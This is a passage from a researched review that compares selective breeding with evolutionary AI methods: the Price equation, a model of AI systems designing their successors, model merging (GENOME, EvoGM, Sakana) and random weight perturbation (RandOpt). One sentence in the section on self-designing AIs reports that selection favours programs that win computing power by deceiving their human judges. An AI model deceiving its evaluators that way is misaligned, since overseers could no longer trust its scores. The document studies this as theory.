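Pettersson, Johansson and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamics of Adaptive Alleles in Divergently Selected Body Weight Lines of Chickens*, also found one probable new mutation. Between generations 40 and 45, selection began to act on a region of chromosome 1 in the high line only, and a single version of it took over within 5 to 10 generations. They did not identify the mutation, but they consider it the most likely reason for the sudden change.

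### Why responses stop

Running out of variation is one of the ways progress can end, and it may have happened in fruit flies selected for alcohol resistance and sensitivity. *Phenotypic and transcriptional response to selection for alcohol sensitivity in Drosophila melanogaster* reports that after 25 generations the resistant lines withstood alcohol for about 18 minutes and the sensitive lines for under 3. Ten more generations of selection produced almost no response, and the heritability estimated from that response was −0.056 (standard error 0.036).

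Other populations stop responding to selection while they still have variation. The low-weight Virginia chickens reached a plateau at about generation 25, which Pettersson and colleagues link to reduced fitness. Castro and colleagues mention that mouse lines selected for wheel running and for nest building stopped responding at around generation 20–25, and suspect that natural selection was opposing the breeders' selection. In such cases adding variation helps little, because the animals with the best scores leave too few offspring.

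### Experiments that started almost uniform

If the founders are nearly identical, recombination has almost nothing to shuffle, and a lasting response to selection must come from mutation or from variation that the researchers overlooked. Durand, Tenaillon and colleagues (2010), in *Standing variation and new mutations both contribute to a fast response*, tested this in two commercial inbred lines of maize, F252 and MBS847. From each line they bred an early-flowering and a late-flowering population by self-fertilising the 10 earliest or 10 latest plants in each of seven generations. All but the early MBS847 population responded significantly, and the late MBS847 plants flowered about 0.4 days later each year.

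Some of the useful variation was already present in the original F252 seed. One of 31 plants tested from that seed carried two versions of a DNA region that explained 35% of the variation in flowering time in the late F252 population. But the statistical model that fitted best also included a constant supply of new variation, either mutations or heritable chemical changes to DNA. Each generation added new genetic variance equal to 1.3–2.5% of the non-genetic variance, compared with 0.04–0.7% in other species.

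Durand, Tenaillon and colleagues (2015) complicate these results in *Dearth of polymorphism associated with a sustained response to selection*, a follow-up to generation 16. They analysed each family separately and found that even the early MBS847 families had responded in the first seven generations. The early families continued to respond until the end. Three of the five late families stopped responding after generation 7, although they still had heritable variation, because their latest-flowering plants were not fertile enough to contribute to the next generation. Another late family responded so strongly that its plants flowered too late in the season to produce viable seed, and the researchers had to drop it.

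The follow-up also weakens the evidence for mutation. The researchers found only dozens of variable DNA markers, all present in the original seed. They call it a paradox that the plants responded to selection for so long with so little visible variation, and suggest that a few mutations may have had effects that depended on the plants' other genes.

Mutation is also biased, and its bias may run against what a breeder wants. *Experimental Evolution with Caenorhabditis Nematodes* (Teotónio, Estes and colleagues, 2017) reviews an experiment in which researchers selected nearly identical worms for larger or smaller bodies for 48 generations. Size fell quickly under selection for small bodies but did not rise under selection for large ones. Mutations that affect this worm's size tend to reduce it, which can explain the difference. In other worm experiments, researchers let harmful mutations accumulate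 until fitness declined and then restored effective selection. Fitness recovered rapidly but never exceeded that of the original worms.

Most random changes don't help. Durand and colleagues (2010) cite an experiment on a virus in which almost 40% of single mutations were lethal and about 4% were beneficial. That 4% is high, which may be because the virus was poorly adapted to the laboratory. Selection can still use rare beneficial mutations, but it needs a large population or a lot of time.

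Recombination makes these mutations more useful. If two animals acquire different good mutations and there is no recombination, their descendants compete, and one of the mutations disappears unless it arises again in the winning line. With recombination, a descendant can inherit both. *Limits to the Rate of Adaptive Substitution in Sexual Populations* (Weissman and Barton, 2012) shows that in large enough sexual populations, adaptation can go only as fast as recombination brings good mutations together, so the supply of mutations hardly matters. Similarly, a developer who improves algebra in one copy of a model and geometry in another needs a way to combine the two improvements, because making more copies would not do that.

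### The Price equation

The *Price equation*, named after George Price, separates what selection contributes to a change from what happens between parent and offspring. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives it for a population made up of different types. Type n has a trait value zₙ and a fitness fₙ, which is the number of offspring it leaves. The change in the average trait value from one generation to the next is

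Δz̄ = Cov(f/f̄, z) + Σₙ sₙ(z′ₙ − zₙ)

where f̄ is the average fitness, sₙ is type n's share of the population after selection, and z′ₙ is the average trait value of its offspring. The covariance is positive when types with high trait values leave more offspring. The sum is the *transmission term*, the average difference between offspring and their parents.

In the developer's loop, the eight fine-tunes had an average true score of 50, and she replaced them all with copies of one that scored 56. The covariance is 6, and the transmission term is zero because the copies are exact. If she then trains each copy further and this adds 3 points on average, the transmission term is 3 and the new average is 59, higher than the best founder's 58. If the training instead lowers scores by 7 points on average, the new average is 49, lower than the original 50.

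In the 100-gene example, recombination leaves the equation's transmission term at zero because offspring have the same average genetic score as their parents. It keeps producing different animals, which allows the covariance to stay positive round after round. Random mutation also produces differences, but it usually makes the transmission term negative.

If the trait is fitness itself, the covariance becomes Var(f)/f̄, which can't be negative. Average fitness therefore never falls when copying is exact, as Ronald Fisher's "fundamental theorem" of 1930 implies, but it can fall when offspring differ from their parents.

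### A model of AI systems that design their successors

Harris asks what happens when AI systems design the next generation of AI systems and humans decide how much computing power each one's descendants get. The model builds on an older one from biology, in which the amounts of the different types change by

y(t + 1) = QF y(t)

Here y(t) lists how much of each type exists at time t. F multiplies each type by its fitness, its success in leaving offspring. Q then redistributes the offspring: its entry Qₙₘ is the probability that a parent of type m has an offspring of type n. If every type produces only its own kind, Q is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and the fittest founder wins. (There is no luck in this model, so good founders can't die out by accident.)

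A small example shows the effect of changing Q. Type A leaves one offspring per round and type B leaves two. In the right-hand column, one offspring in ten differs in type from its parent.

| Starting population | Long-run result with exact copies | Long-run result if one offspring in ten changes type |
|---|---|---|
| All A | All A, average fitness 1 | 18% A and 82% B, average fitness 1.82 |
| 99% A, 1% B | All B, average fitness 2 | 18% A and 82% B, average fitness 1.82 |
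| All B | All B, average fitness 2 | 18% A and 82% B, average fitness 1.82 |

The result depends on whether the starting population contained any B only when copies are exact. With changes, a population of A alone ends with an average well above its best founder, while a population of B alone declines from 2 to 1.82 because changes keep making good offspring worse.

In general, the long-run mix is the leading *eigenvector* of QF, the proportions that stay the same after a round of selection and change. With a finite number of types, the population ends up there from any start that can lead to it, provided that the matrix has a single largest eigenvalue (the growth rate at these proportions). This condition holds if every type can produce every type, including its own, in one round. A looser connection may not be enough. For example, if A always produced B and B always produced A, the population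 would switch back and forth forever.

The long-run winner need not be the type with the highest fitness. Harris considers designs that vary in d dimensions, with a fitness peak of height f_max and width s, and random changes of typical size σ. The population's long-run growth rate is

λ = f_max × [2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν))]^(d/2), where ν = σ²/s².

In two dimensions, a peak of height 2 that is only as wide as the typical change has a growth rate of 0.76. A peak half as high but ten times as wide has a growth rate of 0.90, so selection favors it. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest", and Harris cites virus experiments that confirm it. In the same way, a model that scores very well but deteriorates with any further training could lose to a more robust one.

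For AI systems, Harris replaces the finite list of types with an endlessly branching tree of programs. Each program designs its successors, and a lineage never returns to an earlier program. The result about the starting population's influence fading no longer applies. The first program determines which others are *reachable* through some chain of designs. If several programs exist at the start, each has its own branches.

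Average fitness may not rise on this tree. In the simplest example, each program designs one successor, and every successor is a little worse than the last. There are no alternatives to select from, so fitness can decline to zero. If there are several branches, a program's long-run success depends on the average fitness of its descendants over many generations, so a program that scores well but designs poor successors eventually loses its share of the population.

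Harris proves that fitness converges to the highest reachable value under two extra assumptions, that fitness has an upper bound and that every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself. The locked copies preserve progress already made, and new designs may improve on it. Whether the highest reachable value is far above the first program's fitness or equal to it depends entirely on Q. Because the theory takes Q as given, it can't predict whether real systems will design better successors.

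Fitness in this model is also just the computing power that humans assign. Harris shows that if programs gain fitness both by being useful and by deceiving the people who judge them, evolution selects for both. The model leaves out merging because every program has a single parent.

### Does training resemble breeding?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare training AI models to natural selection. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but humans use contraception, so Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that training will give models the goals developers intend. Critics consider selective breeding a closer match, since developers choose both the training environment and what to reward, much as dog breeders choose which dogs to keep. This dispute is mainly about goals. Whether breeders' results on improvement apply to models is a separate question,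 and breeding differs from selection among models in at least three important ways.

AI models can be copied exactly, so a developer can store the best one, go back to it after a bad round and use it as a parent any number of times. A breeder can't keep a champion cow for a hundred generations, and her calves inherit only part of what made her good. Exact copying makes it easy to avoid decline, but identical copies provide nothing new to select.

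Selection among models also need not involve recombination. Sexual reproduction gives breeders new combinations of genes in every generation, and most of the early gains in the mouse and chicken experiments seem to have come from these combinations. A developer who fine-tunes one parent model at a time gets none. She can merge models by averaging their weights, but this differs from genetic inheritance because an averaged weight may match neither parent's, whereas a calf inherits each copy of a gene whole from one parent.

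The largest difference is probably in how changes arise. Biological mutations are random, whereas most training uses *gradient descent*, which calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the model's error on the training examples and then adjusts the weights to reduce that error. Harris draws a similar contrast between DNA mutations and the strongly directed changes that AI systems would make when designing their successors. In the Price equation, gradient descent acts through the transmission term and can make it positive by design. It doesn't always succeed, because a change that helps on the training examples may do harm elsewhere, as it often did in the self-training loops that Yang and colleagues examined.

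As a result, a population of models can improve over many rounds of training and selection even if selection contributes nothing. Castro and colleagues could credit selection for their mice's longer shinbones because the control line, bred from randomly chosen parents, did not change. A developer can run the same control by training the variants as usual but choosing the next parent at random. If the control line improves as much as the selected one, the training produced the gain.

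## Experiments that merge the weights of selected models

A developer who has improved one copy of a model at algebra and another at geometry can combine the two by merging their weights. Researchers have built several evolutionary loops that use merging, and they report descendants that score higher than every starting model. The gains on test questions are mostly real but smaller than the headline figures suggest, and much of the improvement seems to come from averaging the weights rather than from selection.

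### The arithmetic of merging

Let θ₀ be the list of all the base model's weights and θᵢ the same list for fine-tune i. The *task vector* of fine-tune i is the difference between them,

τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀

and a merged model has the weights

θ₀ + Σλᵢτᵢ

where the coefficient λᵢ sets how much of fine-tune i's change goes into the merge. Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.54 in the first fine-tune and 0.48 in the second. The task vectors contain +0.04 and −0.02 at that position. With both coefficients at ½, the merged weight is 0.51, the average of the two fine-tunes. With both at 1, it is 0.52, which includes both changes in full.

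Merging the merged models again adds nothing that the developer couldn't have made directly from the founders. If the parents have coefficients aᵢ and bᵢ, and a child takes a share t from the first parent, its weights are

θ₀ + Σ(taᵢ + (1 − t)bᵢ)τᵢ

which is again the base model plus a combination of the founders' task vectors. With ten founders, ten numbers therefore describe every model in every later round, even if each model has billions of weights. In mathematical terms, the population never leaves the *span* of the founders' task vectors.

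A developer can enlarge this space by using separate coefficients for different parts of the network. Language models process text through a series of layers, often about 30. With ten founders and 32 layers, the developer can set 320 coefficients instead of 10. A child can then take its early layers from one parent and its late layers from another. The developer can also stack one parent's layers on top of another's, which can make a network deeper than any founder. These methods can produce many more models, but they still build all of them from the founders' weights.

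### How a merge can beat both parents

The span limits a model's weights, but the model can still score higher than every founder. In the invented example below, two fine-tunes each raise one test score from 40 to 80. Adding half of a task vector gives 30 of those 40 points, because the first part of the change helps most.

| Model | Algebra | Geometry | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40 | 40 | 40 |
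| Algebra specialist | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| Geometry specialist | 40 | 80 | 60 |
| Merge with both coefficients at ½ | 70 | 70 | 70 |

The merge has the best average, although it scores below the specialist on each test. Its higher average depends on diminishing returns. If half of each change gave half of the improvement, the merge would score 60 on both tests, and its average would be no better than its parents'. If the two changes interfered with each other, the merge could do worse than either parent.

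A merged model can also score higher than every founder on a single test, when the best weights for that test lie between the founders' weights. It might even solve a problem that neither an algebra specialist nor a geometry specialist could, because the problem needs a step from each field.

### Sakana's experiments

At first, people who merged models chose the mixing coefficients by hand. In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024), Akiba and colleagues at the company Sakana AI instead used an evolutionary algorithm to search over the coefficients for each layer and the order in which the merged model applies its layers.

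In *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion*, a later paper from Sakana AI, Abrantes, Lange and Tang (2025) tried several algorithms on two real specialist models, WizardMath and AgentEvol. WizardMath does well on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and AgentEvol on WebShop, where a model shops on a simulated website.

| Model | GSM8K | WebShop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| WizardMath | 74.22 | 0.00 | 37.11 |
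| AgentEvol | 6.29 | 88.88 | 47.59 |
| Merge: one coefficient for each of 32 layers | 47.19 | 50.93 | 49.06 |
| Merge: ordinary genetic algorithm | 32.20 | 87.91 | 60.05 |
| Merge: natural niches | 40.16 | 86.81 | 63.49 |

The best merge's average score was 16 points higher than the better parent's, but its mathematics score was slightly more than half of WizardMath's, so WizardMath is still the better choice for mathematics alone.

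The winning method, natural niches, merges two models at a time. It picks a random point in the list of weights and mixes the parts before and after that point in different ratios. Repeated merging adds more split points, so the mixtures become finer. To protect diversity, the method divides a fixed amount of credit for each question among the models that solve it, so a model that alone solves a question gets all the credit. A model with a mediocre total score but an unusual skill can therefore survive long enough to be merged. The method favours partners that succeed where that model fails.

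The ordinary genetic algorithm has no such protection, and its population collapsed into near-copies of one model. It finished 3.4 points behind, much as strict selection reduces breeders' long-run progress. Diversity alone was not enough. Another algorithm, MAP-Elites, reserves places for models with particular combinations of scores, so it kept many poor models and averaged only 60.14. Choosing complementary partners may not have mattered much, since the average without it was 63.04 and results varied by about a point between runs.

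The layer-by-layer search did badly, probably because it failed to find good merges that were available to it rather than because layer coefficients are a bad idea. If all 32 coefficients are equal, the result is an ordinary merge with one ratio, and natural niches still averaged 61.15 without split points.

Abrantes and colleagues also ran a small experiment on networks that recognise handwritten digits. Some populations started from random networks and used both merging and mutation. Others started from two trained specialists, one for the digits 0–4 and one for 5–9, and used only merging. The second group ended up less accurate, which the researchers attribute to the lack of mutation.

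### GENOME

In *Nature-Inspired Population-Based Evolution of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a fuller evolutionary loop called GENOME. They fine-tuned gemma-2-2b-it, a small chat model from Google, separately on ten datasets, including code, worked reasoning and conversations. These ten fine-tunes are the founders, and each is a *LoRA adapter*, a small set of extra weights that fine-tuning adds without changing the base model's weights.

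To adapt the population to a new task, GENOME scores models on 200 validation questions. It starts with ten models, each a random mix of two founders, and runs for ten rounds. In *crossover*, the algorithm draws parents in a lottery weighted by score and averages them, giving the better parent slightly more weight. The lottery favors high scorers only mildly, since a model that scores 60 is just 20% more likely to be drawn than one that scores 50. In *mutation*, each model has a 30% chance of having small random noise added to about a fifth of its weights. *Selection* keeps the highest scorers and fills the remaining places by another lottery.

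GENOME+, an extended version, adds two steps. In *succession*, each model has an "experience vector" with one number per weight. The algorithm moves this vector towards the vectors of the best models and away from the vector of the worst, then adds it to the model's weights. In the *ensemble* step, the three best models answer each test question together, by majority vote if the question has a single correct answer.

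Mutation takes the population outside the founders' span, and other steps may too. In an earlier version of the paper, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) start the experience vectors at random values. LoRA also complicates merging, because an adapter stores each change as the product of two small matrices. If a merge averages these matrices separately, as GENOME's formula implies, an equal mix contains a quarter of each parent's change, plus products of one parent's matrix with the other's, which neither parent had.

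The headline gain of up to 54.8% over the best founder is relative and comes from DROP, a reading test that often requires arithmetic. The best founder scored 30.40 there, and GENOME+, which combined the votes of three models, scored 47.06. A single GENOME model scored 35.28, a gain of 16%.

| Benchmark | Best founder | Weighted average of all ten founders | GENOME (one model) | GENOME+ (three models) |
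|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 26.57 | 27.67 | 27.77 | 30.98 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 14.30 | 13.10 | 15.72 | 16.41 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 40.80 | 39.50 | 49.34 | 51.24 |
| ARC-C (science questions) | 57.34 | 69.03 | 70.69 | 74.38 |
| DROP (reading) | 30.40 | 22.60 | 35.28 | 47.06 |
| MBPP (programming) | 31.78 | 28.55 | 43.60 | 43.54 |

GENOME beat the best founder on all 12 benchmarks, with a median relative gain of 13%. One of the larger gains, 32% on the reasoning benchmark BBH, is probably wrong. For the best founder and three other methods, the paper lists a BBH score identical to the method's score on a multilingual mathematics test, which looks like a copying error. Without BBH, GENOME's median gain is 10%. GENOME+ had an average gain of 24% over all 12 benchmarks.

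To see what each step contributes, Zhang and colleagues removed them from GENOME+ one at a time on six benchmarks:

| Change to GENOME+ | Average relative loss |
|---|---|
| No mutation | 3.95% |
| No crossover | 4.23% |
| No initial mixing of founders | 5.87% |
| No succession | 5.97% |
| Random selection of survivors | 10.57% |
| No ensemble | 11.47% |
| No crossover and no mutation | 12.47% |

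Removing both crossover and mutation lowers performance by more than the sum of the losses from removing each alone, so each can partly substitute for the other. The table does not isolate the effect of recombination, because the initial mixing also combines founders. In 500 further runs on MMLU-Pro, more frequent crossover was associated with slightly better scores, and more frequent mutation with slightly worse ones.

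Scores on MMLU-Pro and MATH also rose as the population grew from 10 to 40 models. The added models were probably more mixes of the same 10 original models rather than separately trained ones.

### EvoGM and replacing the founders

*EvoGM* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) searches for one coefficient between −1 and 1 for each fine-tune, without adding noise to the weights. Two small neural networks learn from earlier trials how to turn poor sets of coefficients into better ones. After each round, the best merges replace the pool of fine-tunes, and the algorithm calculates new task vectors from them.

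The new task vectors are combinations of the old ones, so replacing the pool doesn't take the search outside the founders' span, but it does let the search go further in the same directions. A founder's coefficient can't exceed 1 in the first round. In the second round, adding ten merges that each contain that founder's change in full could raise it to 10.

With ten fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-1.5B and a separate search for each of eight benchmarks, the average test score rose from 37.3% for the best single fine-tunes to 41.9% for the merges. Nearly three quarters of the total gain came from GSM8K and NLGraph, a test of reasoning about networks of connected points. The merge scored lower on two benchmarks. Merging can therefore beat the best founder without mutation, at least on some tasks. But with a larger model, Qwen3-8B, the best single fine-tunes averaged 60.0% and the merges 60.3%, and the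 merge scored lower on five of the eight benchmarks.

A single merge for all eight benchmarks did less well. On the small model, it averaged 35.5% on the test questions, above the base model's 32.7% but below the 37.3% from picking the best fine-tune for each benchmark.

In a smaller EvoGM trial with three fine-tunes and two tasks, test accuracy was 40.2% after one round, 41.8% after three and 42.0% after five. Between the third and fifth rounds, accuracy on the validation questions rose by 1.6 points, about ten times as much as on the test questions. When Jiang and colleagues added pool replacement to a competing search method, its average fell from 40.2% to 34.3%, so replacing the pool was not useful in itself.

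### How much comes from selection

GENOME and EvoGM both choose models on one set of questions and report scores on another, so lucky validation scores alone can't explain the gains. Luck does inflate the scores the developer sees during the search. EvoGM's average lead over the base model across its eight benchmarks was 11.8 points on the validation questions and 9.3 on the test questions, so about a fifth of the apparent gain disappeared. The worst case was MMLU-Pro, which had only 70 validation questions. The merge scored 4.3 points higher than the best fine-tune on those questions but 0.8 points lower on the test.

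GENOME may also have used test scores to choose its winning model. Its published pseudocode scores the final population on the test questions and then updates the winner, although the paper's text describes selection using only the validation questions. If the test scores did influence the choice, luck could inflate the winner's score by about 2.4 points (the average inflation from picking the best of ten equally good, independent models with 50% accuracy on 1,000 questions). Several of GENOME's gains are smaller than that.

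Merging seems to help even when selection is weak. When survivors were chosen at random, GENOME+ kept about 40% of its gain over the best founder on GSM8K, scoring 44.96, and half on DROP, scoring 38.50. This run resembles the control line in a breeding experiment, but it did not remove selection entirely, because crossover, succession and the choice of the three voters still used the scores. Zhang and colleagues also tried GENOME with only 20 validation questions, too few to rank similar models reliably. It scored 15.83 on MATH and 33.75 on DROP, compared with 15.72 and 35.28 with 200 questions.

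One possible explanation is that merging undoes damage from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a capable chat model on a narrow dataset can make it worse at other things. If ten task vectors are equally long and point in unrelated directions, their average is only about a third as long as each of them, so the merged model is much closer to the base model than any founder is and may recover abilities that the founders lost. Zhang and colleagues give no scores for gemma-2-2b-it itself, so it's unclear how much of GENOME's gain is recovery. EvoGM's results do include the base model. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the best founder scored 38.4%, the merged model 44.1% and the base model 42.5%. The base model was therefore already 4.1 points above the best founder, which is most of the merged model's 5.7-point gain.

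### Better averages or newly solved tasks

Some of the merged models' improvement carries over to related tasks. Zhang and colleagues evolved a population on MATH and then tested it on GSM8K, where GENOME scored 46.32, above the best founder's 40.80 but below the 49.34 it reached when evolved on GSM8K directly. Abrantes and colleagues merged four image generators and selected only on Japanese captions. The merged model slightly outscored every founder at producing images similar to the original photographs. It also handled English captions well, and its images for the Japanese and English versions of a caption were more alike than any founder's.

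None of these papers reports how many questions a merged model solves that every founder fails, and a higher score doesn't show that there are any. If each of ten founders solved a random 30% of a test, together they would solve about 97% of it. Real founders' correct answers overlap far more because the founders share a base model, but a merged model could easily rise from 30% to 35% by solving only questions that at least one founder already solves.

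Some of the gains from merging may also come from fixing the format of answers that were already right. In GENOME's experiments, a single adapter trained on all ten datasets scored 13.6% on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test where guessing would give 25%. It probably failed to write its answers in the form that the automatic scorer required.

Merging also appears to add little knowledge. On the MMLU-Pro questions that mainly test knowledge, GENOME scored 27.48, compared with 27.90 for the best founder. On those that mainly test reasoning, it scored 25.24, compared with 23.20 for the best founder. This is roughly what one would expect from recombination, since averaging the founders' weights is unlikely to produce a fact that none of them learned.

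### Parents that are too far apart

Merging works only if the same weight does a similar job in both parents. Two networks that start from different random weights can learn the same skills but arrange them differently. If one network's first unit detects edges and its second detects colours, and the other network has them the other way round, averaging the weights produces two units that each respond partly to both. Fine-tunes of one base model usually avoid this problem because they inherit its arrangement. Jiang and colleagues limit their method to such models and note that others would first need some form of alignment.

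Fine-tunes of the same model can also drift too far apart to merge well. For small changes to the weights, the benefit of each change grows roughly in proportion to its size, while the interference between two changes grows with the product of their sizes. Doubling both changes therefore roughly doubles the benefits but quadruples the interference. Abrantes and colleagues, citing earlier work, conclude that merging becomes impractical after extensive training in different directions. They add that there is no established standard measure of compatibility, so a developer can't calculate in advance whether two models are too far apart. The large drop in mathematics performance when they merged WizardMath with AgentEvol may be due to such interference, though they did not test this.

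This creates a conflict for a developer who wants to repeat the process many times. Selection and merging can achieve more when the variants differ more, but if she trains them separately for too long, she may no longer be able to combine them. Abrantes and colleagues suspect, but have not yet tested, that evolution would limit the drift by itself, because a model that became incompatible with the others would leave no good offspring.

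## Experiments that select among random changes to a model's weights

A developer with only one model can't merge it with another, but she can still make variants by adding a little random noise to every weight. GENOME used this simple form of mutation as one step among several. Small random changes do little harm to large pretrained models, and some noisy copies score higher than the original. This is surprising given what we know from biology, where most random changes to an organism don't help it.

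### How often noise improves a model

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, measured this with a quantity they call *solution density*,

δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m]

where θ is the model's list of weights, s is the score on a task, and ε is random noise drawn from a normal distribution, here with a standard deviation of 0.005 for each weight. In words, δ(m) is the chance that a noisy copy beats the original by at least m. If 100 of 1,000 noisy copies score at least 5 points higher, δ(5 points) is 10%.

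The researchers tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights, and density rose with size at every margin they tried. On GSM8K, 0% of the smallest model's noisy copies did at least as well as the original, compared with 64% of the largest model's. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines a few given numbers to make a target number, the share rose from 8% to 60%.

These percentages are for a margin of zero, so they may measure robustness more than improvement. If noise made no real difference to a model, about half of its copies would still match or beat it by luck. The rise at a margin of 5 points is better evidence that some changes help.

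Gan and Isola also argue that the good copies are specialists. They ranked 500 noisy copies on each of seven tasks and calculated

D = 1 − (average correlation between the rankings on two different tasks)

which is 0 if the same copies do best on every task and 1 if the rankings are unrelated. D rose with model size. But luck in testing also makes rankings unrelated. If the copies of a large model hardly differ in true ability, their ranks are mostly noise and D will be close to 1 even though there are no specialists among them.

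Random changes to a model's weights seem to help when the model has learned many things but does not reliably apply the one a task requires. Gan and Isola trained a small network to continue several kinds of curve, such as waves, steps and straight lines, and then added noise to its weights. Different noisy copies continued the same curve as if it were of different kinds, and some fitted a straight line better than the original network did. Noise did not help an untrained network, or one trained only on straight lines, which was already nearly perfect at them.

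### Fifty copies and a vote

Gan and Isola turned this into a method called RandOpt. It makes 5,000 randomly changed copies of a model, scores each on 200 training questions and keeps the best 50. All 50 then answer each test question, and RandOpt uses the most common answer. It selects only once and makes no new copies from the ones it keeps. Because the copies don't depend on each other, they can be tested in parallel. A search with 2,000 copies of a 7-billion-weight model took 3.2 minutes on 200 chips.

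They compared RandOpt with PPO and GRPO, two standard methods of reinforcement learning, and with *evolution strategies*, which add up many random changes over many rounds. They aimed to give every method the same training compute. (By their own formula and settings, though, PPO had only about half as much as RandOpt.) The results for a 3-billion-weight model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, are typical:

| Task | Base model | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategies | RandOpt, 50 votes | Evolution strategies, 50 votes |
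|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 10.0 | 35.3 | 32.6 | 55.6 | 58.4 | 61.9 |
| GSM8K | 79.8 | 83.1 | 83.2 | 85.8 | 87.1 | 87.9 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 58.6 | 64.1 | 64.6 | 61.9 | 68.7 | 67.7 |
| MBPP (programming) | 69.5 | 76.3 | 77.0 | 77.2 | 75.9 | 76.3 |
| ROCStories (putting sentences in order) | 54.7 | 49.0 | 56.3 | 64.5 | 56.5 | 55.0 |
| USPTO (classifying chemical reactions) | 38.5 | 44.7 | 49.7 | 52.9 | 42.3 | 39.8 |

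Across six models and seven tasks, RandOpt scored higher than all three single-answer methods in 26 of 42 cases. But RandOpt used 50 answers to each question, while the other methods used one. When evolution strategies also used 50 votes, RandOpt scored higher in 15 cases, lower in 26 and the same in one.

Voting can greatly improve results without any selection. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and no single wrong answer more than 5% of the time, the most common of 50 answers is almost always right.

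Much of the remaining improvement came from formatting. The GSM8K scorer accepted an answer only if it followed a particular marker, so a model could lose the point for a correct number placed elsewhere. With 3,000 copies of the same Qwen model, RandOpt scored 86.7%. Of that, 19.0 points came from questions the base model had solved but formatted wrongly, and 12.3 came from questions it had got wrong. About 60% of the newly accepted answers were therefore format corrections, and Gan and Isola found that formatting also accounted for a large share of GRPO's gain. The breakdown implies that the base model scored about 56% under this scorer, not the 79.8% in the table, so formatting's share of the table's 7-point gain could be quite different.

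The 12.3 points are not necessarily newly solved tasks either, because the base model answered once and RandOpt answered 50 times. Gan and Isola list a pass@50 for each base model, but those figures can't be pass@50 in the usual sense. On Countdown, the listed pass@50 for the 1.5-billion-weight model is 19.5%, while a majority vote over its samples scores 30.8%. With equal numbers of samples, pass@50 can't be lower than the majority-vote score, because whenever the majority is right, at least one sample is right. RandOpt beats the listed figures in most cases, but this isn't the strong evidence of new abilities that beating a true pass@50 would be.

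RandOpt's gain also comes from 50 models answering together, but the next round of selection needs a single model to start from. Gan and Isola therefore fine-tuned the base model on the 50 models' answers to difficult training questions. The resulting model scored 84.3% on GSM8K, compared with 79.8% for the base model and 87.1% for the 50 models together. This extra step took about 2% as much compute as the original search. However, it used gradient descent, and Gan and Isola did not compare the result with a model trained on the base model's own majority answers, so it's unclear how much the random changes contributed.

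### Similar gains from a frozen model

In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced RandOpt's gains and then asked whether those gains required changing the weights. They first added noise to only one layer, which preserved much of the gain. Then they left all the weights unchanged and altered only the *logits*, the numbers from which a model calculates its probabilities for the next token.

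Each variant in this experiment has its own list of random biases, one for every token in the vocabulary. It adds them to the logits at every step and on every question, which gives the probabilities

pᵢ(v) ∝ p(v) exp(σεᵢᵥ)

where p(v) is the original probability of token v, εᵢᵥ is variant i's random number for that token and σ sets the strength. One variant might be slightly too fond of the word "therefore" and slightly averse to the digit 7. Everything inside the network stays the same. The rest of the procedure is RandOpt's: score the variants on 200 questions, keep the best 50 and let them vote.

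With 5,000 variants of each kind, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. The logit biases did better in three and worse in three, and none of the three losses was on a reasoning task. Dufour and colleagues also tried ordinary sampling, in which the unmodified model answers each question 50 times and the most common answer wins. The results for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct were:

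| Task | One answer | Random weight changes, 50 votes | Random logit biases, 50 votes | Ordinary sampling, 50 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6 | 91.8 | 91.6 | 92.0 |
| GSM8K | 87.5 | 89.6 | 90.0 | 89.0 |
| MATH-500 | 51.0 | 70.0 | 72.7 | 67.3 |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 27.0 | 38.0 | 39.9 | 38.2 |
| MBPP | 62.8 | 73.2 | 72.6 | 73.6 |

On this model, voting alone explains nearly all of the gain. Gan and Isola had also tried ordinary sampling with voting, but it scored only 66.8% on Countdown with the same model. The difference may be due to the sampling temperature, which Dufour and colleagues set to 0.7 throughout.

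Selection matters more in weaker models. On Countdown, the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model scored 24.9% with ordinary voting, 33.2% with selected weight changes and 40.4% with selected logit biases. Selection can't improve ordinary sampling, because the model draws fresh random numbers for every question, so a lucky draw on one question doesn't carry over to the next. In breeders' terms, that luck has zero heritability, whereas a logit bias is heritable because the same bias applies to every later question.

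Selection can find trivial solutions. In the chemistry task, each of the three Qwen models scored exactly 31.9% with either method, the same score as a program that always names the most common type of reaction. For the 1.5-billion-weight model, this was a rise from 6.3%, which could be mistaken for a gain in chemistry expertise.

Selecting a single copy also gained little. On Countdown, the best noisy copy of the OLMo model beat the original by 11 points on the 200 selection questions but by only 2.4 on the test questions. This is regression to the mean, since the best of 1,000 equally good copies would lead by about 11 points on 200 questions if their luck were independent. Noise helped slightly, but choosing among the noisy copies added almost nothing. On 200 held-out questions, a sample of the selected copies averaged 69.7%, randomly chosen copies averaged 69.4%, and the original model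 scored 67.7%.

Averaging the weights of the selected copies also lost most of the gain. The averaged model scored 68.4% on Countdown, much closer to the original's 66.6% than to the committee's result. The selected changes pointed in almost unrelated directions, so averaging mostly cancelled them out, as can happen when fine-tuned models are merged.

These results greatly weaken the case that noise uncovers new experts. The frozen model does no new reasoning when its logits shift, yet its variants perform as well as models with changed weights. Dufour and colleagues also argue mathematically that a small weight change acts mainly through the change it causes in the logits, and their linear approximation reproduced 89.7% of the token choices that noise altered. This argument seems less persuasive, because even training that teaches a model something changes its answers by changing its logits.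 The experiment with random biases is better evidence because the biases contain no information about any question.

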